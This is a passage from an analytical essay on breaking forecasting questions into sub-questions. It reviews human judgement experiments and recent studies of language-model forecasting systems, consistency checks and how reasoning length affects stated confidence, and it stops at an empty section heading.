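The market price is weaker evidence against Silver than it looks, though. A forecast made in August has to average over all the ways Trump might get through four stages, including barely, whereas the traders had seen how he actually got through them. And a 2% event sometimes happens. The mistake would also be hard to detect from a record of Brier scores, since saying 1.6% when the right figure is 11% worsens the expected score by only about 0.009.

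Yudkowsky's other objection to Silver's numbers is that people are reluctant to give extreme probabilities. To match the market, a forecaster would have had to say something like 90% for winning enough delegates and 80% for surviving the convention, and both would have sounded overconfident. The effect of this reluctance compounds as steps are added. If ten steps are all certain and a cautious forecaster gives each 95%, the product is about 60%, and a sceptic can lower it further by adding more steps.

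### Routes missing from the list

Multiplying the probabilities is also valid only if every listed step is necessary. If Frontier's forecaster had reasoned that the airline must first run short of cash and then file, the answer would have been 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%. That omits the 3.6% chance, over 40% of the total probability of filing, that the airline files with cash in hand, perhaps to escape its aircraft leases.

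Gwern Branwen makes this objection about inventions in *Technology Forecasting*, arguing that a technology succeeds if any one approach to it works. The Manhattan Project pursued several methods of producing bomb material, each with formidable obstacles, and needed only one to work. Suppose a route has three steps with a 50% chance each, so that it works 12.5% of the time. With four such routes, all independent, the chance that at least one works is $1 - 0.875^4$, or 41%. A critic who multiplies the steps of only the best-known route may therefore badly underestimate the technology's chance of success, even if the estimate for that route is correct.

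Gwern accepts the multiplication when a law of physics rules out every route or when all the routes pass through the same bottleneck. It is hard to tell when either condition holds. Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) "absolutely ridiculous". Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that the steps were conditional on one another and that there was only one serious route to revival. He gave the main alternative, reviving the body itself, less than a 0.1% chance. Gwern sees ways around nearly every step. For instance, a cryonics company can go bankrupt without its patients thawing. The rules of probability can't settle this disagreement, because it is about cryonics.

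Kaufman also gave an example where multiplying stages works well, the conversion funnel, in which a business estimates what share of the people who see an offer will buy. Breaking the process into steps does much better there than guessing the overall rate. But a business can often count how many people got through each step last month, and those counts are already conditional on the earlier steps, whereas Silver had no such counts for a candidate like Trump.

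### Longer lists, higher totals

Adding up the ways an event could happen guards against missing routes, but it invites the opposite error. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler found that people give an event a higher total probability when its description lists the components than when it lumps them together. Their explanation, support theory, is that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has a degree of support $s$, meaning the strength of the evidence it brings to mind, and the judged probability of $A$ rather than its alternative $B$ is

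$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)} .$$

If $A$ consists of $A_1$ and $A_2$, then their support satisfies $s(A) \le s(A_1) + s(A_2)$, because naming the components brings to mind reasons that the general description did not. Suppose "an airline cancels a tenth of its flights next month" has a support of 2 and the alternative has 8, so the judged probability is $2/(2+8) = 20\%$. Mentioning storms, a strike and a computer failure might raise the support to 3 and the probability to $3/(3+8) \approx 27\%$, although nothing about the airline has changed.

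*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* reports a related bias, in which people's probabilities drift towards equal shares for whatever events the analyst lists. Listing only "files for bankruptcy" and "does not file" would pull the estimated chance of a filing towards 50%. Splitting "does not file" into a merger, a rescue by lenders and business as usual would pull it towards 25%. The same bias would help to explain why people judging a list of pass-or-fail stages give so many of them probabilities near 50%.

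These findings also affect how to interpret Kaufman's estimate. Kaufman's first list of ways cryonics could fail had so many entries for "other" problems that they alone gave a 75% chance of failure. Kaufman later cut most of this. A long list of obstacles raises the judged chance of failure, just as a long list of causes raises the judged chance of an event. A forecaster could therefore estimate the chance of failure from one list and the chance of success from the other, then see how far the sum exceeds 100%.

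### People estimating quantities

Most experiments on decomposition have asked people for quantities rather than probabilities. MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1988) asked, for example, for the value of the passenger cars imported into the United States in the previous year. Some people guessed directly, while others estimated components of the answer. MacGregor and Armstrong later reanalysed the results using the error ratio, which divides the larger of the estimate and the truth by the smaller. On six problems where the answer was above ten million and direct guesses varied widely, direct estimates were typically off by a factor of 99 and decomposed ones by a factor of 3. On five problems with smaller answers and less variation, direct estimates were better, with an error ratio of 1.8 against 2.3.

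MacGregor and Armstrong chose those groups after the fact and left out five of the 16 problems, so they ran their own experiment to test the pattern. They recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and randomly assigned them to estimate either directly or by following steps the researchers had written. The figures are average error ratios.

| Quantity | Direct | Decomposed |
|---|---|---|
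| **Large numbers** | | |
| Car accidents per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest in bushels | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Athletic shoes made per year | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Men's trousers made per year | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| **Small numbers** | | |
| Bank failures in a year | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |
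| Circumference of a half-dollar coin in inches | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Decomposition improved estimates of five of the six large numbers and worsened estimates of three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain on the large numbers as roughly 20-fold, but they got that figure by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios gives a median improvement of about fourfold. By the same method, the median loss on the small numbers is a factor of about 1.5, much smaller than the 458% they report.

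The results for wheat and for Argentine immigrants fit the rule about $S/\sqrt{n}$. For wheat, the middle half of the direct guesses covered 3.3 digits, or a factor of about 2,000. People found each component easier, and the recombined estimates covered only 0.9 digits. For Argentine immigrants, people disagreed as much about each component as they did about the answer, and multiplying widened the range from 1.0 digit to 2.1. One component was the population of the United States, which half the subjects misjudged by a factor of about two or more. In *Divide and Conquer?* (1993), a study of how decomposition affects accuracy and calibration, Henrion, Fischer and Mullin avoided this error by telling people the population. Their subjects also rated the components easier than the whole, according to MacGregor and Armstrong.

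The rule assumes errors that average zero, so it doesn't explain the largest gain in the table, which was for the number of car accidents. Most people who guessed that number directly were far too low. The middle half of their guesses ran from 100,000 to about 1.5 million, but the true figure was 24.1 million. The recombined estimates varied more than the direct guesses but were much closer to the truth on average.

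Forecasting questions rarely resemble the wheat problem. Nobody can overestimate a 30% chance by more than a factor of 3.3, so there is much less room to improve on a direct judgement. The closest parallel is estimating the chance of a very rare event. MacGregor and Armstrong's example is the chance that an American will die of botulism next year, which they put at one in 100 million.

The experiment also measured how confident people were that their answers were within 10% of the truth. Those who guessed directly put the chance at 38.9% on average, but only 10.9% of their answers were that close. Those who used steps put it at 32.6%, and 9.0% of their answers were that close. Overconfidence fell from 28.0 points to 23.6 only because people became less confident, as the share of close answers also fell. Working through the parts may have made people notice how little they knew. In Schoenegger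 and colleagues' study, by contrast, almost every kind of prompted reasoning made language models' forecasts bolder.

The researchers wrote the steps in these experiments, so their subjects never had to decide how to split the question. Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989), in *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, trained people to write their own steps to check an answer they were given. The subjects learned to write complete and useful breakdowns, but a factual error in one of the steps could seriously bias the result.

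### People forecasting events

The evidence on splitting probabilities roughly matches what the arithmetic suggests. Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988), in *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability*, had 36 people forecast real compound events, both directly and by giving the separate probabilities that the chain rule multiplies. The recombined forecasts were no better calibrated than the direct ones and no better at distinguishing events that happened from those that did not. When people judged events directly, they also did about as well on compound events as on simple ones, which removes much of the reason for splitting compound events. A study of 36 people could have missed a small gain, but it tests multiplied forecasts more directly than studies of quantity estimates do.

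Averaging over scenarios has done better. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher gave business students 32 general knowledge questions. For some answers, the students gave a probability directly, and for others they gave probabilities conditional on a related event, which the researchers combined into an average. An average cannot be more extreme than the most extreme number in it. The combined answers were more accurate on a scoring rule of the same type as the Brier score, and more consistent when the students repeated the questionnaire. The researchers attributed this to averaging out random error and to fewer extreme answers.

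Neither benefit requires new insight into the question. Splitting a question on one related event takes three judgements: the chance of that event, the chance of the answer if it happens, and the chance of the answer if it does not. Three direct judgements made on different days would also average out some random error, and a formula could shrink the extreme answers. The experiment compared the method with a single direct judgement, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the split itself.

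Shrinkage may also explain an apparent success in a more recent experiment. In *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024) asked 96 people in April 2019 for three forecasts, such as whether the British prime minister, Theresa May, would call an election within 30 days. Each person gave a direct probability, then estimated the lowest chance of winning at which May would call an election ($b$) and her actual chance of winning ($c$). The researchers combined $b$ and $c$ using four rules, three of which beat the direct forecasts on the Brier score.

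The fourth rule did worse. It said 100% if $c$ was greater than $b$, 0% if it was smaller, and 50% if the two were equal. One of the successful rules was

$$\hat{P} = \frac{e^{c}}{e^{c} + e^{b}} .$$

Since $b$ and $c$ both lie between 0 and 1, this formula always gives a forecast between 27% and 73%. People who knew little about a subject often made bold direct forecasts that were wrong, and any rule that pulled those forecasts towards 50% would have improved their average score. Gomez and colleagues noticed this pull, and also found that the recombined forecasts seemed to help the worst forecasters and harm the best. About half the recombined forecasts still scored worse than a flat 50% would have, and the three questions provided only three outcomes to learn from.

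Afterwards, the participants forecast the same three events directly a second time. Most kept their first number, but those who changed it improved their Brier score by 0.05 on average. Thinking about May's position apparently improved their forecasts without a formula to recombine the parts, although the people who chose to revise may simply have been those who knew that their first answer was careless.

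This supports a reader's objection, in the comments on *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, that people who break a question into parts spend longer thinking about it, so any improvement might come from the extra thought. The same objection applies to the success of superforecasters. Gomez and colleagues note that Tetlock and his co-author Dan Gardner consider this kind of splitting a key to that success, but superforecasters also work harder at their forecasts than most people do. Another reader suggested that sub-questions might take up time that a forecaster would have spent on better considerations.

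The same article quotes a 2006 review of research on judgement in forecasting by Lawrence and colleagues. They found surprisingly little work from the previous 25 years on when decomposition helps, and only a few studies that compared it with a control group. They wrote that many proposals rested on "an act of faith", or on the fact that a decomposed forecast leaves a record its maker can defend. The successes they cite come from extending a series of past figures, such as monthly sales, where forecasters did better if they estimated the trend, the seasonal pattern and the random variation separately. Those parts have natural definitions and supporting data, unlike the stages of a political campaign. They also passed on a warning that splitting can reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar than the whole, or when making so many judgements tires the forecaster.

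*The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* proposes a direct test. About four forecasters would spend 20 minutes on each forecast, randomly assigned either to split the question or to make a control forecast. The article does not specify how the control forecasts would be made. Fixing the time would answer the objection about effort, but the plan calls for only 70 forecasts. Even if every question got both kinds of forecast, and the pairs varied no more than in Schoenegger and colleagues' study, 70 pairs would reliably detect a difference in Brier score only if it were about 0.04 or larger. None of the 37 prompts in that study worsened the score by that much.

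## Forecasting systems that answer sub-questions first

Language models can research each part of a question before estimating it, which the people in those experiments mostly could not do. They can also consider all the parts together when making the final forecast, without multiplying anything.

### One question through the system

One of Bosse and colleagues' questions asked whether the UK's Sentencing Bill, introduced on 2 September 2025, would become law by the end of that year. Their system handles such a question in four steps:

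1. An agent, meaning a model that can search the web repeatedly, researches the main question.
2. An agent writes three to five sub-questions whose answers should be informative about the main one. For the bill, these might be whether the House of Commons will finish with it by early November, whether the House of Lords will amend it, and whether ministers need it in force by January. (These three are invented.)
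3. GPT-5 researches each sub-question and gives it a probability.
4. Gemini 3 Pro reads the original research, the sub-questions, their research and GPT-5's forecasts, and gives one probability for the main question.

In the last step, Gemini combines the sub-forecasts without a fixed formula, so it can ignore a bad sub-question, and small errors don't automatically compound as they would if the sub-forecasts were multiplied. But nobody can check how the final number follows from the sub-forecasts, and a model may combine them badly. Alur and colleagues found that a model did so when asked to merge several forecasts.

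### The test on 500 questions

Bosse and colleagues drew 500 questions at random from their set of 1,499 and compared Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts with and without the sub-question material.

| Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts | Brier score | Calibration error | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 questions, no sub-questions | 0.141 | 0.026 | 0.091 |
| 500 questions, with sub-questions | 0.132 | 0.008 | 0.083 |
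| All 1,499 questions, no sub-questions | 0.134 | 0.013 | 0.085 |

The whole improvement came from calibration. With sub-questions, Gemini's probabilities matched the observed frequencies better, and this drop in calibration error improved the score by 0.018. But refinement also fell, meaning the probabilities were slightly worse at separating the events that happened from those that didn't, and this worsened the score by 0.008.

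A formula can often improve calibration without any sub-questions. If a perfect correction removed all calibration error from both sets of forecasts, the plain forecasts would score 0.115 and those with sub-questions 0.124. A correction fitted on other questions would not work that well, but rescaling could still erase or even reverse the sub-questions' lead.

The models overestimated how often questions would resolve yes, an error that would have been easy to correct. Their average forecasts on the full set ranged from 37% to 42%, but only 29% of the questions resolved yes. Bosse and colleagues noticed that questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved no. Asking a model about each stage of a bill might lower its forecasts by making it account for the steps that remain. A one-line reminder that official plans usually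 run late might also lower them.

The plain forecasts may also have done worse than usual on this sample by chance. Their calibration error was twice as high on these 500 questions as on the full set, which left more room for improvement.

Bosse and colleagues resampled the 500 questions 10,000 times to see how much the result depended on the choice of questions. The forecasts with sub-questions scored better in 94.4% of the resamples. That implies a standard error of about 0.0057 for the difference, and a 95% confidence interval from 0.002 worse to 0.020 better. Bosse and colleagues call the improvement significant, but it falls short of the usual two-sided standard. Reliably detecting a gain of 0.009 would take roughly 1,500 questions, about as many as they had in total.

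The experiment also had no control for the extra research on the sub-questions, which GPT-5 did two days after the rest. The delay probably mattered little. About ten weeks remained until the last deadline, so if outcomes became known at an even pace, two days would settle about 3% of the questions and improve the average score by about 0.004. The real effect was probably smaller, because many questions that resolved no could do so only at the deadline.

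The difference in the amount of research is a more serious problem. GPT-5 might have found equally useful material by searching for longer on the main question, and a third set of forecasts based on such a search would have tested this. Better evidence should normally raise refinement, because it helps a model tell which events will happen. Refinement fell, which counts equally against two explanations for the gain, that GPT-5 had more evidence and that the sub-questions uncovered something important. But the drop is small enough to be due to chance, so it doesn't rule out either explanation.

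### Choosing the sub-questions

Splitting a question adds no information by itself. Let $q$ be the chance that Frontier Airlines keeps enough cash, $p_1$ the chance that it files for bankruptcy if it does, and $p_0$ the chance if it does not. If a forecaster's numbers already agree with one another, recombining them returns the original forecast. The forecast improves only if research changes one of the parts. If the research moves $q$ to $q'$ and tells the forecaster nothing else about a filing, the expected Brier score improves by

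$$(p_1 - p_0)^2 \, \mathrm{Var}(q') .$$

With the earlier invented figures of 90%, 4% and 50%, learning for certain whether Frontier would keep enough cash would improve the expected score by 0.46² × 0.09, or 0.019. Research that was equally likely to lower the 90% to 80% or raise it to 100% would improve it by only 0.002. A good sub-question therefore needs an uncertain answer that research can make less uncertain and that would change the main forecast.

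Reber and colleagues tested whether models can predict which sub-questions their own forecasts will depend on. They call a sub-question a crux if repeated forecasts of the same event differ on it and its answer could change the conclusion. In their larger test, a small OpenAI model, gpt-5.4-nano, forecast each of 59 college basketball games nine times from a fixed set of scouting reports, so none of the disagreement came from different search results. The same model then compared the forecasts in pairs and listed the factual questions on which they differed.

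Separately, the model read all the scouting reports and predicted where the forecasts would disagree, without seeing the forecasts. For Iowa State against Kentucky, one disagreement it predicted was whether free throws would be decisive. One of the actual disagreements was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

For each game, Reber and colleagues pooled up to 25 predicted and 25 actual cruxes, grouped those that the same evidence would settle, and counted the groups containing both kinds. Some groups will contain both by chance, with a probability that depends on their size. With 25 of each kind, a group of two has a 51% chance of being mixed if the "predicted" and "actual" labels are random. To find the chance level, they kept the groups fixed and shuffled the labels.

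On average, 13.4% of the groups contained both predicted and actual cruxes, compared with 39.2% after shuffling, which gives the level expected by chance. The overlap was below chance in 55 of the 59 games. If the predicted cruxes had been a random sample of the actual ones, the two figures would have been about the same, so the model was mostly predicting disagreements about other things. Asking the model for more specific cruxes narrowed the gap by about a third, but only because the chance level fell.

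The result was similar for 15 Metaculus questions, where the overlap was 39.9% and the chance level was 70.9%. There the predicting model saw only the question, while the forecasting model searched the web, so some of the disagreements may have been impossible to foresee. Reading a single finished forecast helped. Cruxes taken from one forecast overlapped with the full set about as much as expected by chance on Metaculus, and came much closer to the chance level in basketball, at 18.8% against 25.1%. A system may therefore do better if it makes a first forecast before writing its sub-questions.

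The predicted cruxes may still have been useful despite these results, because disagreement is a poor measure of importance. If nine forecasts all wrongly assumed that an airline had plenty of cash, its cash would not be a crux by Reber and colleagues' definition, although it might be the best thing to research. Their count also gives every crux equal weight, regardless of how much it would change the forecast.

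Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, measured importance more directly, by how far the answer to a sub-question moves a prediction market. They took 293 resolved questions from Polymarket. For each one, eight models read up to ten news articles and proposed a sub-question that should resolve within a given 30-day window. Another model then searched later news for the answer and the time it became known. If the market price of the main question averaged $p$ in the 24 hours before that time and $p'$ in the 24 hours after, the sub-question scored

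$$p'\log_2\frac{p'}{p} + (1-p')\log_2\frac{1-p'}{1-p}$$

bits. The score is zero if the price stays the same and grows as the price moves further. Averaged over many sub-questions, it estimates how much their answers reduce uncertainty about the main outcome.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits. Choosing a moment at random in the window would have scored 0.007, and choosing the moment of the largest price change, which is known only in hindsight, would have scored 0.129. For a market starting at 50%, these three scores correspond to moves to about 57%, 55% and 71%. Only Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 did significantly better than random timing. Scores correlated closely with general ability across the eight models, so the stronger models released since then may choose better moments.

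A sub-question's score depends heavily on when its answer arrives. One main question was whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6's sub-question was whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1's was whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. The market moved when police arrested two people, so Claude's sub-question scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, when traders already knew about the arrests, and DeepSeek's scored 0.002 bits. For someone forecasting at the start of the window, the two sub-questions would have been about equally useful to research.

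Dai and colleagues also gave three smaller models the sub-questions together with their eventual answers. With Claude Opus 4.6's sub-questions, the average Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.176, and AUROC, a measure of discrimination, rose from 0.690 to 0.730. Sub-questions from all eight models improved the Brier score, but those from some models did not improve AUROC.

The forecasters in this test knew the future answer to each sub-question, which no real system does. The 0.022 gain is therefore a rough estimate of the most such forecasters could gain from one well-chosen sub-question. A system that has only a better-informed probability for the answer should gain much less from each sub-question.

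### When the forecasts contradict one another

A system that forecasts several related questions may give answers that cannot all be right. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka and colleagues measured how often this happens. They asked models about sets of related events, one question per call, and checked the answers against ten rules of probability. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%.

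The table shows four of the rules. The middle columns show how often OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, broke each rule at least as badly as a forecaster who gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%. The last column shows how closely violations of each rule were associated with worse Brier scores across all the forecasters tested, first on platform questions and then on news questions.

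| Rule | Broken, platform questions | Broken, news questions | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 58% | 52% | 0.60 and −0.36 |
| Chain rule, two events | 41% | 66% | 0.92 and 0.71 |
| Chain rule, three events | 30% | 54% | 0.78 and 0.75 |
| Law of total probability | 47% | 45% | 0.20 and −0.11 |

Forecasters need the chain rule and the law of total probability to combine answers to sub-questions, and o1-mini often broke both. If a model gives 60% directly but its answers to the sub-questions combine to 45%, a system has to choose one or compromise. The correlations suggest that models that obey the chain rule also forecast better, but this may be partly because stronger models do both.

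Paleka and colleagues then tested whether making forecasts consistent would make them more accurate. Their program took forecasts from GPT-4o-mini, generated related questions, and replaced the answers with nearby probabilities that satisfied a chosen consistency rule. For example, if the model gave an event a 60% chance and its opposite 50%, the program would change these to about 55% and 45%. They repeated this up to four times. The forecasts became more consistent with the enforced rule, but not reliably with the other rules, and did not reliably become more accurate.

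This is less surprising than it sounds, because many wrong forecasts are consistent. Someone who answers 50% to every question obeys the rule about opposites and the law of total probability. The program also cannot identify which of the conflicting numbers is wrong. If the 60% was right, moving it to 55% makes the forecast worse.

Yuan and colleagues' newer system improved accuracy by reconciling related forecasts. However, it used a model trained for the task, which can learn which forecasts to weight more heavily, and repetition alone could explain much of the gain.

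### Computing the final probability by formula

In some systems, the model answers the sub-questions and a program calculates the forecast from those answers. This guarantees that the forecast follows from the answers, though the answers can still be wrong.

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *BIRD*, applied the idea to decisions such as whether a site is suitable for a charging station. A model lists relevant factors and rates 128 random combinations of them on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". A program then finds the probability $p_j$ for each factor value that best reproduces those ratings through the formula

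$$P = \frac{\prod_j p_j}{\prod_j p_j + \prod_j (1-p_j)} .$$

Two factors that each give 75% on their own give 90% together, and three give 96%. For a particular site, the model identifies which factor values the description supports, and the program averages over the unknown factors.

Feng and colleagues report that BIRD's probabilities agreed with human judgements in 30% more cases than the model's direct estimates did. Agreement with people is a weaker test than accuracy on real outcomes. BIRD's formula also starts from even odds, a poor assumption for forecasting. In a question set like Bosse and colleagues', where 29% of questions resolve yes, that starting point would be 21 points too high.

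In CHAIN, Liu and colleagues combine chains of causes separately for each side of the question. If a side has chains with strengths $\Phi_1, \dots, \Phi_n$, their combined strength is $1 - \prod_i (1-\Phi_i)$. Three separate chains of 20% give 49%, but three descriptions of the same chain should still give 20%, so the program first removes chains that overlap too much. It then combines the rest and blends the result with the model's own forecast. Removing this combination step worsened DeepSeek-V3's Brier score on all eight question sets, by 0.009 on average.

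*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes a stricter comparison. Its system splits the evidence rather than the question. The starting probability comes from one call to the model, or from past data where available. In separate calls, the model then judges how strongly each piece of evidence supports each possible answer, without seeing the other pieces. A program keeps one piece from each group that shares a source and combines the judgements using Bayes' rule. In the baseline, the model reads the same evidence all at once and makes a forecast in a single call.

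On a subset of their questions, Chen and colleagues also gave the baseline the same starting probability and about the same number of tokens:

| Method | Tokens per question | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading of all the evidence | 5,733 | 0.269 | 0.184 |
| One reading, same starting probability | 6,521 | 0.251 | 0.151 |
| Average of two readings, same starting probability | 11,753 | 0.250 | 0.147 |
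| LEAP | 11,508 | 0.206 | 0.088 |

The starting probability accounts for 0.018 of the improvement and the second reading for almost none, which leaves 0.044 for judging the evidence separately and combining it by formula. Without a starting probability, LEAP scored 0.281, worse than the simplest baseline. When the program stopped removing evidence from shared sources, calibration error rose to 0.158.

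These controls are better than those in most studies of decomposition, but the gain is less consistent in the main comparison. There, LEAP improved the Brier score for three of five models and slightly worsened it for the other two. It still chose the right answer more often with all five, by 2 to 8 percentage points, which rescaling alone would be unlikely to achieve. The questions mix real forecasts with browsing tasks whose answers are already on the web, so the gain on forecasts alone could be larger or smaller.

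*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* tested a Bayesian prompt that had the model do similar updating within a single reply, and the prompt made forecasts worse. It may matter that LEAP uses separate calls, so the model cannot adjust a judgement to fit a conclusion it has already reached, and that a program does the arithmetic.

In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) tested a formula on live questions. Their system, AuditForecast, first looks for a quantitative model that fits the question. If the question is whether a share price will pass some level, for example, it can calculate a base probability from how much the price usually moves. It then lists developments the calculation leaves out, such as a ceasefire, and gives each a multiplier for the odds, like the Bayes factors in the Frontier run. To avoid the double counting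 that spoiled that run, AuditForecast checks that each development is missing from the base probability and does not overlap with the others.

With GPT-5.4, AuditForecast scored 0.123 on Polymarket questions, compared with 0.134 for an ordinary search agent using the same model and 0.149 for the market price when the system made its forecasts. On Kalshi, another prediction market, the corresponding scores were 0.087, 0.103 and 0.106. Each system ran its own searches, so the two did not have the same evidence.

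Much of the advantage seems to come from the base probability. On 369 questions about whether a value would pass a threshold, the base probability alone scored 0.098, and the multipliers improved the score only to 0.094. Two forecasting models that extend a series of past values scored 0.124. Questions about share prices are closer to arithmetic than most political forecasts are, because an accepted formula provides much of the answer.

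Cao and colleagues also compared the formula with a version in which the model weighed the same kinds of factors in prose. On 37 events, the formula scored 0.0764 and the prose version 0.0815. If the paired differences varied as much as in Bosse and colleagues' experiment, the standard error would be about 0.02, four times the difference. This test isolates the final step better than the others do, but 37 events are far too few to settle whether a formula combines the factors better than the model does.

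Any bias in a formula's inputs also affects its forecast. After the events had resolved, another model reviewed AuditForecast's multipliers for share prices and judged that 73% pointed in the right direction. Many more were too strong than too weak. Suppose the base probability is 30% and three developments should each have a multiplier of 1.2. The forecast should be 43%, but if the model gives each development 1.5, the formula returns 59%.

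## How longer reasoning changes stated confidence

When no formula computes the final probability, the model generates it as text after its reasoning. One 2025 study found that reasoning models state their confidence more accurately than ordinary models do, but two others from that year found that more reasoning could make models more overconfident. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers changed, what they asked and what they counted as correct.

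Most of these studies use questions with known answers. The model answers each question and states its confidence, the probability that its answer is right. The researchers then check how often answers given with the same confidence are right. The results may not fully apply to forecasting. Forecasters also need to know when they are likely to be wrong, but they are uncertain about the world as well as about their own memory.

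### Turning the reasoning on

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. They used 1,000 questions from each of six sets, two with short factual questions and four with harder multiple-choice ones. All the models had to work through the question, assess their confidence and then pick one of ten ranges, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". Because the ordinary models also wrote out steps, the study compares two styles of reasoning and does not test reasoning against direct answers.

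In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every measure of confidence. One non-reasoning Qwen model chose the confidence ranges around 85% or 95% for more than 80% of the trivia questions in TriviaQA. Its reasoning counterpart spread its confidence ratings more widely but rarely went below 55%.

The Qwen3 comparison deserves little weight, although it should be the cleanest because users can switch the same model's thinking mode on and off. Its reported expected calibration error on TriviaQA fell from 0.207 to 0.063 with thinking on, but the published figures for that mode match those for QwQ, a different model, to three decimal places on all six question sets. One set of figures is probably a copy of the other. Without these two models, the count is 21 out of 24, so the main result still holds.

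A test on a single model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, gives better evidence. Yoon and colleagues removed parts of its reasoning, or all of it, and had it answer again. These are the results on TriviaQA:

| Reasoning before the answer | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.157 | 0.782 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.154 | 0.837 |
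| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.179 | 0.734 |
| None (forced answer) | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.206 | 0.689 |

Reasoning raised accuracy by only three points, but AUROC rose from 0.689 to 0.782, which rescaling the original confidence scores could not have achieved. On trivia, reasoning seems to have made the model's confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The gap may overstate the benefit, because forcing a reasoning model to answer can put it at a disadvantage.

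Removing the alternatives and backtracking from the reasoning undid the whole improvement in calibration error without lowering accuracy. Yoon and colleagues conclude that these habits caused the improvement. But GPT-4.1, which edited the reasoning, kept only the parts that supported the final answer, so the model may have become overconfident simply because it was reading a one-sided argument. Under either explanation, one-sided reasoning is a poor basis for a probability. Arguing both sides isn't a sure remedy, though, since Halawi and colleagues' scratchpad included arguments for both sides but didn't reliably improve forecasts.

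Having the model think explicitly about its confidence made little difference. Without it, calibration error rose from 0.042 to 0.063 on TriviaQA and fell slightly on NonambigQA, the other factual set.

Yoon and colleagues also interrupted models at regular points in their reasoning and asked for an answer and a confidence level. The reasoning models' confidence mostly became more accurate as they went on, but the ordinary models' did not. On NonambigQA, the ordinary models' Brier scores were best before they had written any steps and worse by the end. This discouraging result is the closest the study comes to testing step-by-step prompting.

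The style of reasoning mattered more than its length. When Yoon and colleagues showed non-reasoning models three examples of a reasoning model exploring and doubting, the models' stated confidence became more reliable on both sets of factual questions. For GLM-4, calibration error on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796, while accuracy rose by less than two points. Making reasoning models reason for longer by adding "Wait" to the end of their reasoning brought no reliable gain.

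### Larger thinking budgets

In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) tested the same model with different thinking budgets. They took 300 sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists label many of their statements with low, medium, high or very high confidence. The model had to guess each sentence's label without seeing it. The researchers scored the labels from 0 to 3 and compared the model's average with the scientists' average.

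As Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning budget grew from 0 to 384 tokens, its average stated confidence went from 6% too high to 21.3% too high. The overestimate also grew, from 15.6% to 35.6% with a budget of 320 tokens, on an international cancer agency's ratings of the strength of evidence that various substances and exposures cause cancer.

The effect on accuracy is less clear. On the climate sentences, accuracy was 41.7% without thinking, peaked at 45.0% with a small thinking budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and was back at 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. With 300 sentences, each figure has a standard error of nearly three points. The early gain amounts to only ten sentences, and comparing the highest and lowest points on the curve exaggerates the fall between them.

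This also differs from calibration in the usual sense, because the model's output never includes a probability that its own guess is right. The overestimate is an average, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Gemma 2B, a very small model, had almost no overestimate even though it guessed only 33.9% of the labels correctly, compared with 25% by chance.

Taken alone, a comparison of different models in the same study would instead suggest that reasoning reduces overconfidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, overestimated by 0.07 on the 0-to-3 scale, compared with 0.23 for the older Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.28 for GPT-4o, which are not reasoning models.

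The labels may explain part of the budget effect. An IPCC label describes how much evidence there is and how far experts agree, so a statement can be true and still have only medium confidence. A model that thinks of reasons why a statement is true may therefore drift towards "high". A statement's wording is also a strong clue to its label. OpenAI's o3 refused to label all 300 sentences at once and eventually wrote a short program that searched for phrases such as "very likely" and "suggest". The program labelled 40.7% of the sentences correctly, almost as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash did without thinking.

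Search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%, and Lacombe and colleagues conclude that information matters more than reasoning. But a search can find the label, because the test sentences come from public reports that print it in brackets after each one. Lacombe and colleagues describe no attempt to block those reports. The gain is therefore weak evidence about how search helps a model judge an open question. El Lahib and colleagues found similar leaks of outcomes in forecasting tests.

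### More confidence in wrong answers

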